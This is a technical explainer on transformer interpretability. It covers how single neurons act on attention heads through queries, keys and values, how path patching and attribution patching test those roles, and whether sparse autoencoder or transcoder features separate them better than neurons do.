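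| | Query | First key | First score | First token's attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both writes present | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Query-side write removed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Key-side write removed | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Both removed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 |

Removing the query-side write lowers the score by 2 and removing the key-side write lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by 4, not 5. Each single removal also eliminates the both-sides part, so adding the two losses counts that part twice. Starting from the head without the neuron, adding the separate gains leaves that part out, because the query-side write alone adds 1 and the key-side write alone adds 2, but together they add 4.

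How much of the 4 comes through the query therefore depends on how we count it. It is 1 if we add the query-side write first, 2 if we add it last, and 1.5 if we split the both-sides part equally.

The balance also changes with the neuron's activation. If the activation doubles at both positions, the score becomes 4 × 3 = 12. The query-side part doubles to 2 and the key-side part to 4, but the both-sides part quadruples to 4. If the query and keys were all 0 without the neuron, the both-sides part would be the whole effect, and the first score would be 1 with both writes and 0 if either were missing.

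Wang doesn't count the both-sides part as a separate route because its strength, computed from the weights, can't exceed either the query-side or the key-side coupling coefficient. In GPT-2 small, it was at most 0.35 times the smaller coefficient for every pair of heads. This limit applies only to the weights. On a given prompt, the both-sides part can be larger than the query-side part when the rest of the residual stream at the attended position matches the neuron's query-side write poorly.

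In one example from a large model, similar information acts on both the query and key sides. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku in much the same way, using learned directions called features instead of neurons. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Part of the relevant heads' scores came from pairs of features for names of aunts and uncles, one at the attending position and one at the attended position.

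### Separating the key and query effects in current models

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two sides contribute when one added vector changes both. They wrote prompts with ten labelled tokens, added a vector representing a concept to the stream at one of them, and asked the model which token, if any, they had changed.

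They identified 32 heads in each model, called gate heads, that influence whether the model reports a change at all. Adding the concept vector changed these heads' keys and values and also their query at the last position. The resulting change in the score for position $t$ is

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\Delta k_t \cdot q^{\mathrm{new}} + k_t^{\mathrm{old}} \cdot \Delta q}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}$$

where $q^{\mathrm{new}}$ is the query after the change and $k_t^{\mathrm{old}}$ is the key before it. They subtracted each term from the gate heads' scores in turn and counted how often the model still named the right token:

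| Model | Nothing subtracted | Query term subtracted | Key term subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 43.6% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 83.1% | 58.2% |

For concepts that the models usually located well, both terms contributed in all three models, and the key term contributed more.

However, the key term's advantage depends partly on a convention. The formula pairs the change in keys with the new query, so the key term includes the both-sides part. In the worked example, 3 of the 4 points would go to the key and 1 to the query under this convention. Zou and colleagues point out that the convention matters most for Gemma, where the change in the query was about a quarter of the query's original length.

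The query term was 0.63 to 1.63 times the size of the key term, but it was spread thinly over about 90 positions, so it did little to direct the heads to the right one. The size of a neuron's effect on a query is therefore a poor guide to its effect on attention.

The experiment differs from the single-neuron case in two ways. The concept vector entered the stream at one token, so earlier components must have carried its effect to the last position. The four-part split covers only direct writes. Zou and colleagues also chose the vector's strength to make the task as easy as possible, so the vector probably changed the stream much more than one neuron usually does.

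### How the effect depends on the other tokens

In the worked example, even removing both writes lowers the attention weight only from 0.998 to 0.881, because the second token is a weak competitor. With a stronger competitor, the effects are larger and can change direction. Suppose the second token's key is 1.5 instead of 0:

| | First score | Second score | First token's attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
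| Both writes present | 6 | 4.5 | 0.818 |
| Query-side write removed | 4 | 3 | 0.731 |
| Key-side write removed | 3 | 4.5 | 0.182 |
| Both removed | 2 | 3 | 0.269 |

The query-side write raises the first token's weight from 0.731 to 0.818 when the key-side write is present, but lowers it from 0.269 to 0.182 when the key-side write is absent. A larger query in this head shifts weight toward the token with the larger key, and the key-side write determines which token that is. So even the sign of a neuron's query-side effect can depend on the keys.

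Whether more attention to a token helps the answer depends on the other tokens too. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) works this out by differentiating the softmax. Let $c_j$ be what the head would add to the answer's logit if it attended only to position $j$, and let $S$ be what it adds with its current attention weights. Then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,(c_j - S), \qquad S = \sum_k a_{ik}\,c_k$$

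Raising a token's score increases $S$ only if that token would contribute more than the head's current average. Suppose $c_1$ is 1 and $c_2$ is 0. When the first token's attention weight is 0.5, raising its score increases $S$ at a rate of 0.25 per unit. When the weight is 0.998, the rate is about 0.002, so a neuron that acts by raising this score has almost no effect.

The softmax also cancels any change to the scores that is equal at every position. If the neuron in the original example added 1 to both keys, the scores would be 6 and 3, and the first token's weight would be 0.953, the same as with no key-side write. A neuron that is about equally active on every token could therefore write strongly to a head's keys without changing where the head attends. In a model with rotary position encoding, the cancellation is usually not exact because the effect of the same key-side write varies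 with distance.

### How attention controls the value-side effect

If a head's attention weights stay fixed, a neuron's effect through the value is proportional to the neuron's activation, which makes it easier to measure than an effect through the query or key. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses this difference to measure how features affect a head. It compares a feature's direction with the head's value weights to measure the effect on the value, but for the query and key it removes the feature from one input at a time and measures how much the attention pattern changes.

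But the attention weight multiplies everything the neuron adds to the value, and the neuron itself may have changed that weight. In the example with the stronger competitor, suppose the neuron also adds 1 to the first token's value. This adds 0.818 to the head's output with the neuron's key-side write and 0.182 without it, so the key-side write makes the value-side effect about four and a half times larger. If the information is useful and the key-side write was needed to retrieve it, calling the neuron only "value-side" would leave out most of the reason it worked.

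A neuron can also weaken the effect that other neurons have through a head's value vectors. When neuron 3594, the example from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, shifts the attention of head 0 in layer 5 to the first token, whatever other neurons added to the value vectors of later tokens has less effect on the head's output, even though those neurons' activations and write vectors haven't changed.

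### Many heads read the same neuron

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a neuron in layer 0 can affect 11 × 12 × 3 = 396 query, key and value inputs in later layers, while a neuron in layer 10 can affect only 36. These counts exclude later feed-forward neurons and the output layer, which also receive the neuron's output.

The same feature can act on the queries of two heads and have opposite effects on their attention. Kamath and colleagues found this when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow. At the word "yellow", features for that color acted on the queries of two groups of heads. Their match with banana features raised the score for "banana" in one group, which the researchers called concordance heads, and lowered it in the other, called discordance heads. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in only these heads' query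 inputs, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

With grouped-query attention, a group of four heads has four query matrices but shares one key matrix and one value matrix, so it has six separate inputs instead of twelve. A neuron can still have different roles in different heads of the group. Suppose it adds $(1, 0)$ to the shared key. If one head's query is $(3, 1)$ and another's is $(-2, 4)$, this raises the first head's score by 3 and lowers the second's by 2, before division by the square root of the head's width. Each head also has its own attention weights and output matrix, so a change to the shared value can be important for one head and irrelevant for another.

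### The same neuron at different positions

A neuron at any position before the last can affect the final position's prediction only through the key or value of a head in a later layer. Before that key or value is computed, the neuron may also change the query at its own position, and so change what that position collects from earlier tokens.

Kamath and colleagues traced a sequence of this kind in a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". At "Sally", features for first names act on the queries of heads that attend back to a title, and these heads bring information about "Aunt" to "Sally". Features at "Sally" then represent the name of an aunt and act on the keys of later heads, which attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and help the model predict the name again. A neuron at "Sally" that contributed to the first-name features would be query-side for the first group of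 heads, but part of its effect on the prediction would pass through the keys of the second group.

A query-side write changes how one position attends, while a key-side write can change how every later position attends. Because each later position has its own query, the same write at "Sally" could attract attention from one later word and repel it from another.

Feed-forward blocks can influence the attention that GPT-2's heads give to the first token through both their queries and their keys. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) measured this attention in layers 4 to 11, averaged over all heads and over the tokens in the second half of each text. Skipping all feed-forward blocks cut it to 0.283, about half its usual level. The paper explains the drop by proposing that the first feed-forward block amplifies the position signal at the first token, which would be a key-side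 effect. But neurons such as 3594 influence the same attention from the query side at later tokens, and skipping every block removes their output too, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each side.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) points out that removing a head at every position also blocks routes through earlier positions that later layers read again. Removing a single neuron at every position would similarly combine its query-side effects at some tokens with its key-side and value-side effects at others.

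### What activates a neuron also depends on the context

Even a neuron with a stable output can receive its input from different heads on different prompts. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied "next-token neurons", whose write vectors closely match the direction of one vocabulary token. The study took the 40 best matches in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 large and, for each neuron, found the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most.

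They took the dot product of each earlier head's output with the neuron's read vector to find the heads responsible. They called a head active on a prompt if this product was more than two standard deviations above the average. One head activated a neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". Neuron 364 in layer 31, which promotes "number", received input from one head in phrases like "peaked at number one" and from another in "mobile number" or "passport number".

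Neo and colleagues then had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and use this description to classify new prompts. The average score in GPT-2 large was 0.575, and guessing would give about 0.5, so most descriptions were not very accurate. The scores were low partly because GPT-4 failed to recognize heads that respond to repeated phrases.

Removing the heads provides better evidence. The predicted token's probability fell more on prompts where the removed head was active than where it was not, and the difference was statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2. But the drops were small compared with the original probabilities. Neo and colleagues suggest this may be because similar heads were also active or backup heads took over.

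The study also can't show how common such context-dependent links are, because it selected for them by keeping only heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's top prompts. This filter excludes heads that activate a neuron on nearly all of those prompts.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) gives a similar example with larger effects. Neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small is one of several that adjust the model's confidence in its predictions. Its average activation on repeated text is about 9, and ablating the strongest induction head lowers this to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average output on repeated text lowers the activation only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating, not to the particular token the head copies.

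### Does a role belong to the neuron?

One can reasonably argue that a role is a property of the neuron itself, because the neuron's write vector is the same on every prompt. Neuron 364, for example, promotes "number" whether the text is about music charts or passports. Neo and colleagues argue that next-token neurons are more likely than other neurons to behave consistently across contexts. Most of the prompt sets they checked drew on at least three datasets, so the consistency is less likely to come from one type of text.

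But this works best for effects on the output layer, which reads the neuron through the same matrix on every prompt, with no attention weight in between. For effects on attention, the query-side and key-side parts both contain the rest of the stream at another position, so the neuron's weights and activation aren't enough to calculate them.

Researchers often give attention heads names that reflect this dependence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, so that the other name should come next. It identified four heads that change the queries of later heads so that these attend less to the repeated name, and called them "S-Inhibition Heads". The name describes what the four heads do to particular later heads on this kind of sentence. Kamath and colleagues likewise label heads by their role on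 the prompt they are studying, and don't expect a head to have only that role on other text.

One could go further and assign roles only to pairs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into smaller parts and writes the attention score on a given input as a sum over pairs of one query-side part and one key-side part. This avoids dividing a pair's contribution between its two members. Some choices can still be arbitrary if the parts overlap. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), which splits queries into components for different kinds of information, notes that any overlap between two components counts towards whichever one it removes first.

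The algebra supports the second view for anything that acts through an attention score, but a neuron can still have a stable query-side role if the key it matches is present on every prompt. Neuron 3594 comes close to this, because the first token's key is always the same in the models studied. The key of a particular name may be absent from some prompts, so it would be safer to describe a neuron that matches it as query-side for a given head, at a given kind of token, on the prompts tested.

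Even for next-token neurons, only experiments can show how far such a description applies. Neo and colleagues studied only prompts that strongly activated each neuron, and they leave open what these neurons do at lower activations, when their token is unlikely to come next.

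## How is a neuron's role tested on a given prompt?

Path patching can be applied to a single neuron to find out which input of an attention head the neuron acts through. This means removing the neuron's output from one input at a time, leaving the other inputs unchanged, and rerunning the model from that head onwards.

### The procedure

The test starts with two prompts, one under study and one that supplies replacement activations. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) pairs a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country with the same prompt about Beijing. Replacing a neuron's activation on the Barcelona prompt with its activation on the Beijing prompt removes what the neuron contributed about Barcelona but keeps what the two prompts have in common, such as their format. The test also needs a measure of the answer, such as the log probability of "Spain" or the logit of "Spain"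 minus that of "China".

The next step is to replace the neuron's activation for every component that reads it and rerun the model. The resulting change in the measure is the neuron's total effect, which combines its effects through every route to the answer. A neuron with a small total effect may still have a role, because effects through different routes can cancel.

Then come the tests of single inputs. Let the neuron have write vector $w$, activation $m_i$ at position $i$ and replacement activation $m'_i$. Leaving normalisation aside, the three tests change a later head's vectors as follows, one at a time:

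$$q_i \to q_i - (m_i - m'_i)\,W_Q w, \qquad k_j \to k_j - (m_j - m'_j)\,W_K w, \qquad v_j \to v_j - (m_j - m'_j)\,W_V w$$

In the query test, the head recomputes its scores, attention weights and output using the changed query and the original keys and values. Components between the neuron and the head keep their original outputs, so the test measures only the neuron's direct effect on the head's query. The layers after the head then run as usual. With grouped-query attention, testing one head's key or value requires a changed copy of that key or value that only this head uses.

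Each test should record the head's attention weights, its output and the answer's score, because a large change in one can come with little change in another. A neuron might shift half of the head's attention from one token to another that carries the same information, which changes the weights but hardly changes the output. The output could also change a lot in directions that don't affect the answer's score.

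One repeats the tests for each later head and each position, and also removes the query-side and key-side writes together, because their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) makes the general point that the effect measured by patching a component is the sum of the component's own effect and an interaction with whatever the rest of the model computes on that prompt.

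A coarser test covers all heads at once by removing the neuron while holding every attention weight at its original value. Any remaining effect can't have passed through a query or a key. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a similar result for vectors added to steer whether a model refuses requests. Freezing all attention scores lowered steering performance by only 8.83%, so those vectors seem to work mostly without redirecting attention.

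### The prompt pair limits which roles can appear

In the Barcelona example, both prompts end by asking for a country. A neuron at the last position that responds to this request may direct heads to the city, but its activation is probably about the same in both prompts. Replacing one activation with the other therefore changes almost nothing, so the neuron seems to have no query-side role. Kramár and colleagues note that a head's queries can have negligible effects for this reason.

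To test such a neuron, one could keep Barcelona and change the request, for example by asking for the language instead. Each pair of prompts tests neurons that carry information about the part that varies, whether that is the city or the request.

### Heads that act through other heads' queries

*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching in 2022 and applied it to whole attention heads, to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On average, the model gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the repeated name. The contrast prompts used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names.

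The researchers first found three "name mover" heads, which write the answer directly by attending to the correct name and copying it. They then replaced each earlier head's output with its output on the contrast prompt, but only in the name movers' query inputs. Replacing the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads mentioned earlier caused a clear drop in the logit difference. When the researchers patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Since only the queries had been changed, this is strong evidence that the four heads act through the name movers' queries.

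But the study didn't run the same test on the name movers' keys and values. The researchers reasoned that the value matrices simply copy names, and that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. The result shows that the four heads are query-side for the name movers, but it doesn't show that the keys are unimportant.

They then tested the inputs of the S-Inhibition Heads, one step further back. The values mattered most, and the queries had no significant effect. Two heads that detect repeated tokens affected the answer through both the keys and the values of the S-Inhibition Heads, but in opposite directions. Removing either head entirely would show only its net effect.

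The procedure froze all the other attention heads between the patched head and the head that reads its output, but recomputed the feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation. Its "direct" effects therefore include routes through feed-forward neurons. A neuron tested this way would be classed as query-side even if it only activated a second neuron that wrote to the query.

### Testing all three inputs of a head

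Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through a model. They also reversed the test by keeping only the paths hypothesized to be important and replacing everything else with activations from a different text.

They tried this on two induction heads in a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks. In the standard account, an induction head's query needs only the current token, its key needs only the output of the previous-token head, and its value needs only the token to copy. A hypothesis scored 100% if the loss on every token stayed the same, and 0% if the result was as bad as replacing everything that passed through the induction heads.

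| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 48.7% | 53.3% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| Refined account | 72.6% | 55.8% | 86.2% | 48.6% |

In the refined account, the induction heads also read what all the first-layer heads wrote about the relevant token. Several of those heads attend partly to their own position and so write a transformed copy of the token there, which the induction heads evidently use in their queries and values. The key's score hardly rose, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take as a sign that tokens before the previous one also matter. Even for this well-understood kind of head, the obvious writers explained only about half to two thirds of each input's contribution.

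*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reports the simplest version of the three tests. The model had two layers of one head each and learned a symbolic form of the two-names task, with 60 possible prompts. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second head's query input lowered accuracy by about 100%, compared with about 93% for the value input and about 27% for the key input.

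These drops add up to 220%, so they can't be shares of a whole. The query result is also below the roughly 17% accuracy expected from picking one of the six names at random, so the subtraction did more than remove information. It probably gave the head an input unlike any it had received in training, which may account for part of the drop.

### Replacement values, normalisation and direct effects

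Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 on the prompt under study, 0.5 on the contrast prompt and 2 on average, and each unit of activation adds 1 to a head's score for some token. Setting the activation to zero lowers the score by 2.5. Replacing it with the contrast activation lowers the score by 2, and replacing it with the average lowers the score by 0.5.

The mean keeps any information that is constant across the prompts used to compute it. *Interpretability in the Wild* averaged over the contrast prompts because an average over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name is repeated. Zeroing gave noisy results in that study. Wang adds that later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant, so removing it by zeroing can make the head look more important than it is.

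Mean replacement, however, can miss a neuron's effect. If a neuron is equally active on every prompt and always keeps a head switched off, replacing its activation with the average changes nothing, whereas setting it to zero would show the effect.

One can also run the test in reverse, starting from the contrast prompt and inserting the neuron's activation from the original. Kramár and colleagues describe this as testing whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer, rather than necessary for it. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, removing one has no effect, but inserting one restores the answer. When the model needs both, removing one destroys the answer, and inserting only one doesn't restore it.

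Layer normalisation can hide part of the effect of removing neurons. Suppose the answer's score before the final normalisation is 10 and the divisor is 5, so the logit is 2. If a group of neurons supplies 2 of the 10, removing them lowers the logit to 1.6 when the divisor is frozen, but only to 1.78 when the divisor is recomputed and falls to 4.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that removing a head tends to shrink the divisor, which amplifies the remaining logits. Removing a single neuron usually changes the divisor very little. In a query test, recomputing the divisor also rescales the rest of the query, which can sharpen or flatten the head's attention whatever direction the neuron writes in.

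The difference between direct and total effects can be much larger. *reward-lens* (2026) compared them in a reward model, a language model trained to score answers. On one pair of answers, the last feed-forward block made the largest direct contribution to the score, 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward block had the largest effect, 30.31, though its direct contribution was unremarkable. Ranking neurons by what they add to the logits would be a similarly unreliable way to find the neurons the answer depends on.

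### Scanning many neurons with gradients

Each exact test requires another run of at least part of the model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Testing each later head's inputs separately would multiply the number of tests.

Attribution patching replaces the exact tests with a linear estimate. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer measure $\mathcal{L}$:

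$$\hat I = (m' - m)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every neuron on a pair of prompts. Like other gradients through the whole model, it adds up all the routes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes an extension called edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of single connections. For a neuron and one head's query, the estimate is

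$$\hat I_{\mathrm{query}} = (m'_i - m_i)\,(W_Q w) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q_i}$$

with the same form for the key and the value. This keeps the three roles apart and costs little more than the original estimate.

The linear estimate can fail badly when the softmax is saturated, meaning that one token already has nearly all the attention. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the correct one's score is 6 points higher, which gives it an attention weight of 0.998. Replacing the query lowers this lead by 8 points, to −2, and the weight falls to 0.119. At the starting point, the weight changes by only about 0.0025 per point, so the linear estimate predicts a fall of 0.02 instead of 0.88. The estimate can also fail for a token that starts with very little attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a weight of $\alpha$ becomes large only after the score rises by about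 $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is about 7 points for a weight of 0.001.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model:

$$\hat I_{\mathrm{query}} = \sum_j (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

Here $a'_{ij}$ are the attention weights computed with the replaced query. Keys get a similar correction, summed over the positions that attend to them. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, many of the important queries and keys that the plain estimate missed changed attention a lot when replaced, and the correction recovered most of them.

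However, the correction treats a head's whole query or key vector as the component under test. The estimates for feed-forward neurons still use the ordinary gradient, which passes through the softmax of later heads. One could apply the correction to a single neuron's write by recomputing the softmax for each neuron-head pair.

When a head is saturated, even exact tests of single neurons can miss their combined effect. Suppose 16 neurons each supply half a point of the 8 points in the example. Removing one lowers the attention weight by only 0.0016. The 16 separate results add up to 0.026, but removing all 16 together lowers the weight by 0.88. Detecting this effect requires removing the neurons as a group.

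A different error occurs when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a neuron raises the answer's score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later components, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the indirect part by 10% makes the estimated total 0.1, a tenth of the true value. The corrected method, AtP\*, repeats the estimate with the gradient through a different layer blocked each time, then averages the absolute values of the results. Of the three most important neurons that this step recovered in one Pythia-12B example, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. Measuring only the total effect of ablating such a neuron would hide its two strong, opposing roles.

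Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide which components to test exactly. This removes false positives, but it can miss important components with low estimates. To limit that risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could be. They evaluated the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and a few kinds of prompts.

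More recent work also suggests checking the estimates for each model and task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) derives a second-order correction and predicts where the linear estimate is least accurate. For the two-names task, it predicts large errors in Pythia-410M and small ones in GPT-2, so a successful check on GPT-2 may not carry over to other models.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found the linear estimate unreliable for mean replacement and used integrated gradients instead, with 32 steps between the average activation and the actual one. With enough steps, the result equals the ablation effect by definition, so agreement between the two is not evidence about the mechanism, as the paper acknowledges. Computing 32 gradients per component also takes more compute than running the ablation.

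### When other components take over

Removing a component can have little effect even when the component matters for the task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads began to copy the correct name, and one head that normally works against that name started to favor it. The researchers called eight of the replacement heads "Backup Name Mover Heads" and suggested that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, may have produced them.

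Wang found similar redundancy in the heads behind induction. The weights alone had identified a group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small that included the five clearest induction heads and the previous-token head. Wang replaced the outputs of different parts of this group with their averages and measured the loss of in-context copying on repeated random tokens. Each part had five random control sets with the same number of heads in each layer:

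| Heads removed in GPT-2 small | Copying lost | Random heads (median) | Random heads (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Previous-token head and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

When the previous-token head and the other 24 heads are removed separately, the losses in copying add up to 15.4%, but removing them together reduces copying by 72.9%, probably because each can largely make up for the loss of the other. The five induction heads and the remaining 25 show the reverse pattern, with separate losses that add up to 133.7%. This would be expected if the two sets handle successive steps of the same process, because breaking either step stops the copying.

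In GPT-2-medium, removing the five clearest induction heads reduced copying by only 4.7%. Removing the other 42 heads in their group reduced it by 75.4%, and removing all 47 reduced it by 93.4%. Testing the five heads alone would have suggested that they hardly matter, although their attention patterns fit the task almost perfectly.

Something similar can happen within a single head, because its attention weights add up to 1. If "Barcelona" appears twice in a prompt, lowering the attention score of one occurrence moves attention to the other, and the answer may not change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair. It proves that the gradient with respect to one token's score can then be close to zero even when the answer depends strongly on that token's attention weight. A neuron that is key-side at both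 occurrences would look unimportant unless one removed its write from both keys together.

For a single neuron, compensation distorts the total effect most. It distorts the single-input test less, because that test can measure the change in the head's attention before any later component responds. Neurons that write similar things to the same query can still hide one another's effects.

### Controls

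Removing a neuron's write might change attention only because of the write's size. The natural control is to remove the write of another neuron in the same layer, at the same position, from the same input of the same head, where the removal changes the write by the same length. If this changes attention just as much, the result is little evidence that the tested neuron's direction matters. Removing the tested neuron's write from other heads, and from the other two inputs, shows whether the effect is specific to the claimed role.

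Wang's experiments show why the spread of the controls matters. In Pythia-160m, ablating the 300 neurons with the strongest connections to the induction heads removed 4.2% of copying. Five random sets, matched by layer but not by activation, removed a median of 0.9%, but one of them removed 17.9%, so the result looks more meaningful when compared with the median alone than with all five sets.

Matching controls by layer can also mislead. In Pythia-2.8B, the induction group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the layer-matched controls had to include 222 heads from the group itself. These controls removed 90.5% of copying, while controls of the same size drawn only from outside the group removed 2.9%. In GPT-Neo, even random sets from outside the group removed 63.5%, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

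Testing on unrelated prompts helps to detect general damage. If removing a neuron's write from one head's query also makes the model worse at arithmetic or ordinary text, the neuron's role is broader than its label suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching unrelated internal states and repeating the test on new families of prompts. New prompts are especially important after a wide search. If one tests all 396 head inputs that a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 small can reach, the largest measured effect tends to be an overestimate. One should therefore choose the neuron and the head on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

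Anyone reporting an average also has to make clear which tests it covers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, warns that researchers often don't state the replacement value, the measure or the reference prompts, although all three affect the outcome. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats any claim about a component's effect as an average over a stated population of interventions.

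An average over many prompts can hide the role being tested. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to one particular name and had large effects on single prompts but small ones on average. If a neuron is query-side only when the prompt mentions Barcelona, an average over a hundred cities would barely show it, so the results for single prompts are worth reporting alongside the mean.

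## Do learned features or sparser models separate the roles better than neurons?

The tests described so far all treat the neuron as the unit. A neuron can have several roles for two reasons. First, it may respond to several unrelated things, each of which matters to a different part of the model. A better choice of unit would separate these roles. Second, a head's query, key and value matrices all read the same residual stream, so anything that writes to the stream can affect all three. Changing the unit doesn't solve this second problem unless the weights change too.

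### Superposition

A model can represent more features than its stream has dimensions by giving them partly overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. In two dimensions, for example, three features can have directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, a neuron that reads its direction receives 1 and neurons that read the other two each receive −0.5. A ReLU turns −0.5 into zero, so the overlap causes no error. If the first two features are present together, each of their readers receives only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

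A single neuron can also be active for several unrelated features, such as surnames and closing brackets. One head may use the neuron's output in its keys to find a surname in a text about people, while another head moves that output through its values in computer code. Separate units for surnames and brackets would then have one role each. But if some heads find surnames through their keys and others copy them through their values, the surname unit still has two roles.

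### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from inside a model using only a few active units at a time. These units are the learned features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k, \qquad f_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

The encoder vector $e_k$ determines when feature $k$ is active, and the decoder vector $d_k$ is the direction the feature contributes. The formula is almost the same as for a feed-forward block, but training pushes most of the activations $f_k$ to zero. A transcoder has the same form, but predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input.

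Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether such features are easier to understand than the original neurons. They applied the same benchmark to both in five models with up to 9 billion parameters. These are some of the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Neurons | Ten most active neurons | Random model |
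|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the output's variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1 | 0.160 | 1 |
| Predicting activity from a written summary | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Detecting a concept from a few units | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Splitting one concept over many units (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Separating two correlated concepts | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

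For the second measure, a language model summarizes what activates a unit and uses the summary to predict the unit's activity on new text. Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and learned features are similarly interpretable. The uncertainty is large, about ±0.25 for this measure, so the differences could be due to chance.

However, the randomly initialized model scores 0.679. Neurons score only 0.03 above this baseline and the autoencoder's features 0.10 above it, so the raw scores make the two look closer than their gains over the baseline do. If we keep only the ten most active neurons for each token, neurons score nearly as high as the features, but those ten explain just 16% of the variance in the block's output.

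One of the authors also rated 50 randomly chosen units of each kind without knowing where they came from. There was a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 15 autoencoder features and 27 transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from superficial patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. The number of units that responded to a broader concept was similar, at 8, 9 and 11. (Geva and colleagues' annotators found a pattern in every neuron, but by a looser standard.)

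Most of the transcoder's learned features don't closely match any neuron. For 66% of its 16,384 features, no neuron's write vector had a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more with the feature's decoder vector. Only 527 features had a match above 0.9. The transcoder may have separated concepts that the neurons combine, or it may have produced features that the model doesn't use. Ye and colleagues say their analysis can't distinguish these explanations.

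None of these measures tests whether a head reads a feature through its query, key or value input. A feature's decoder vector passes through the query, key and value matrices just as a neuron's write vector does. Wang notes that learned features could be added to the coupling map as readers and writers, but leaves this to future work. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes features that help a head attend to a token and features that activate a later unit directly. Learned features can therefore have different roles, and their definition does not limit a feature to one.

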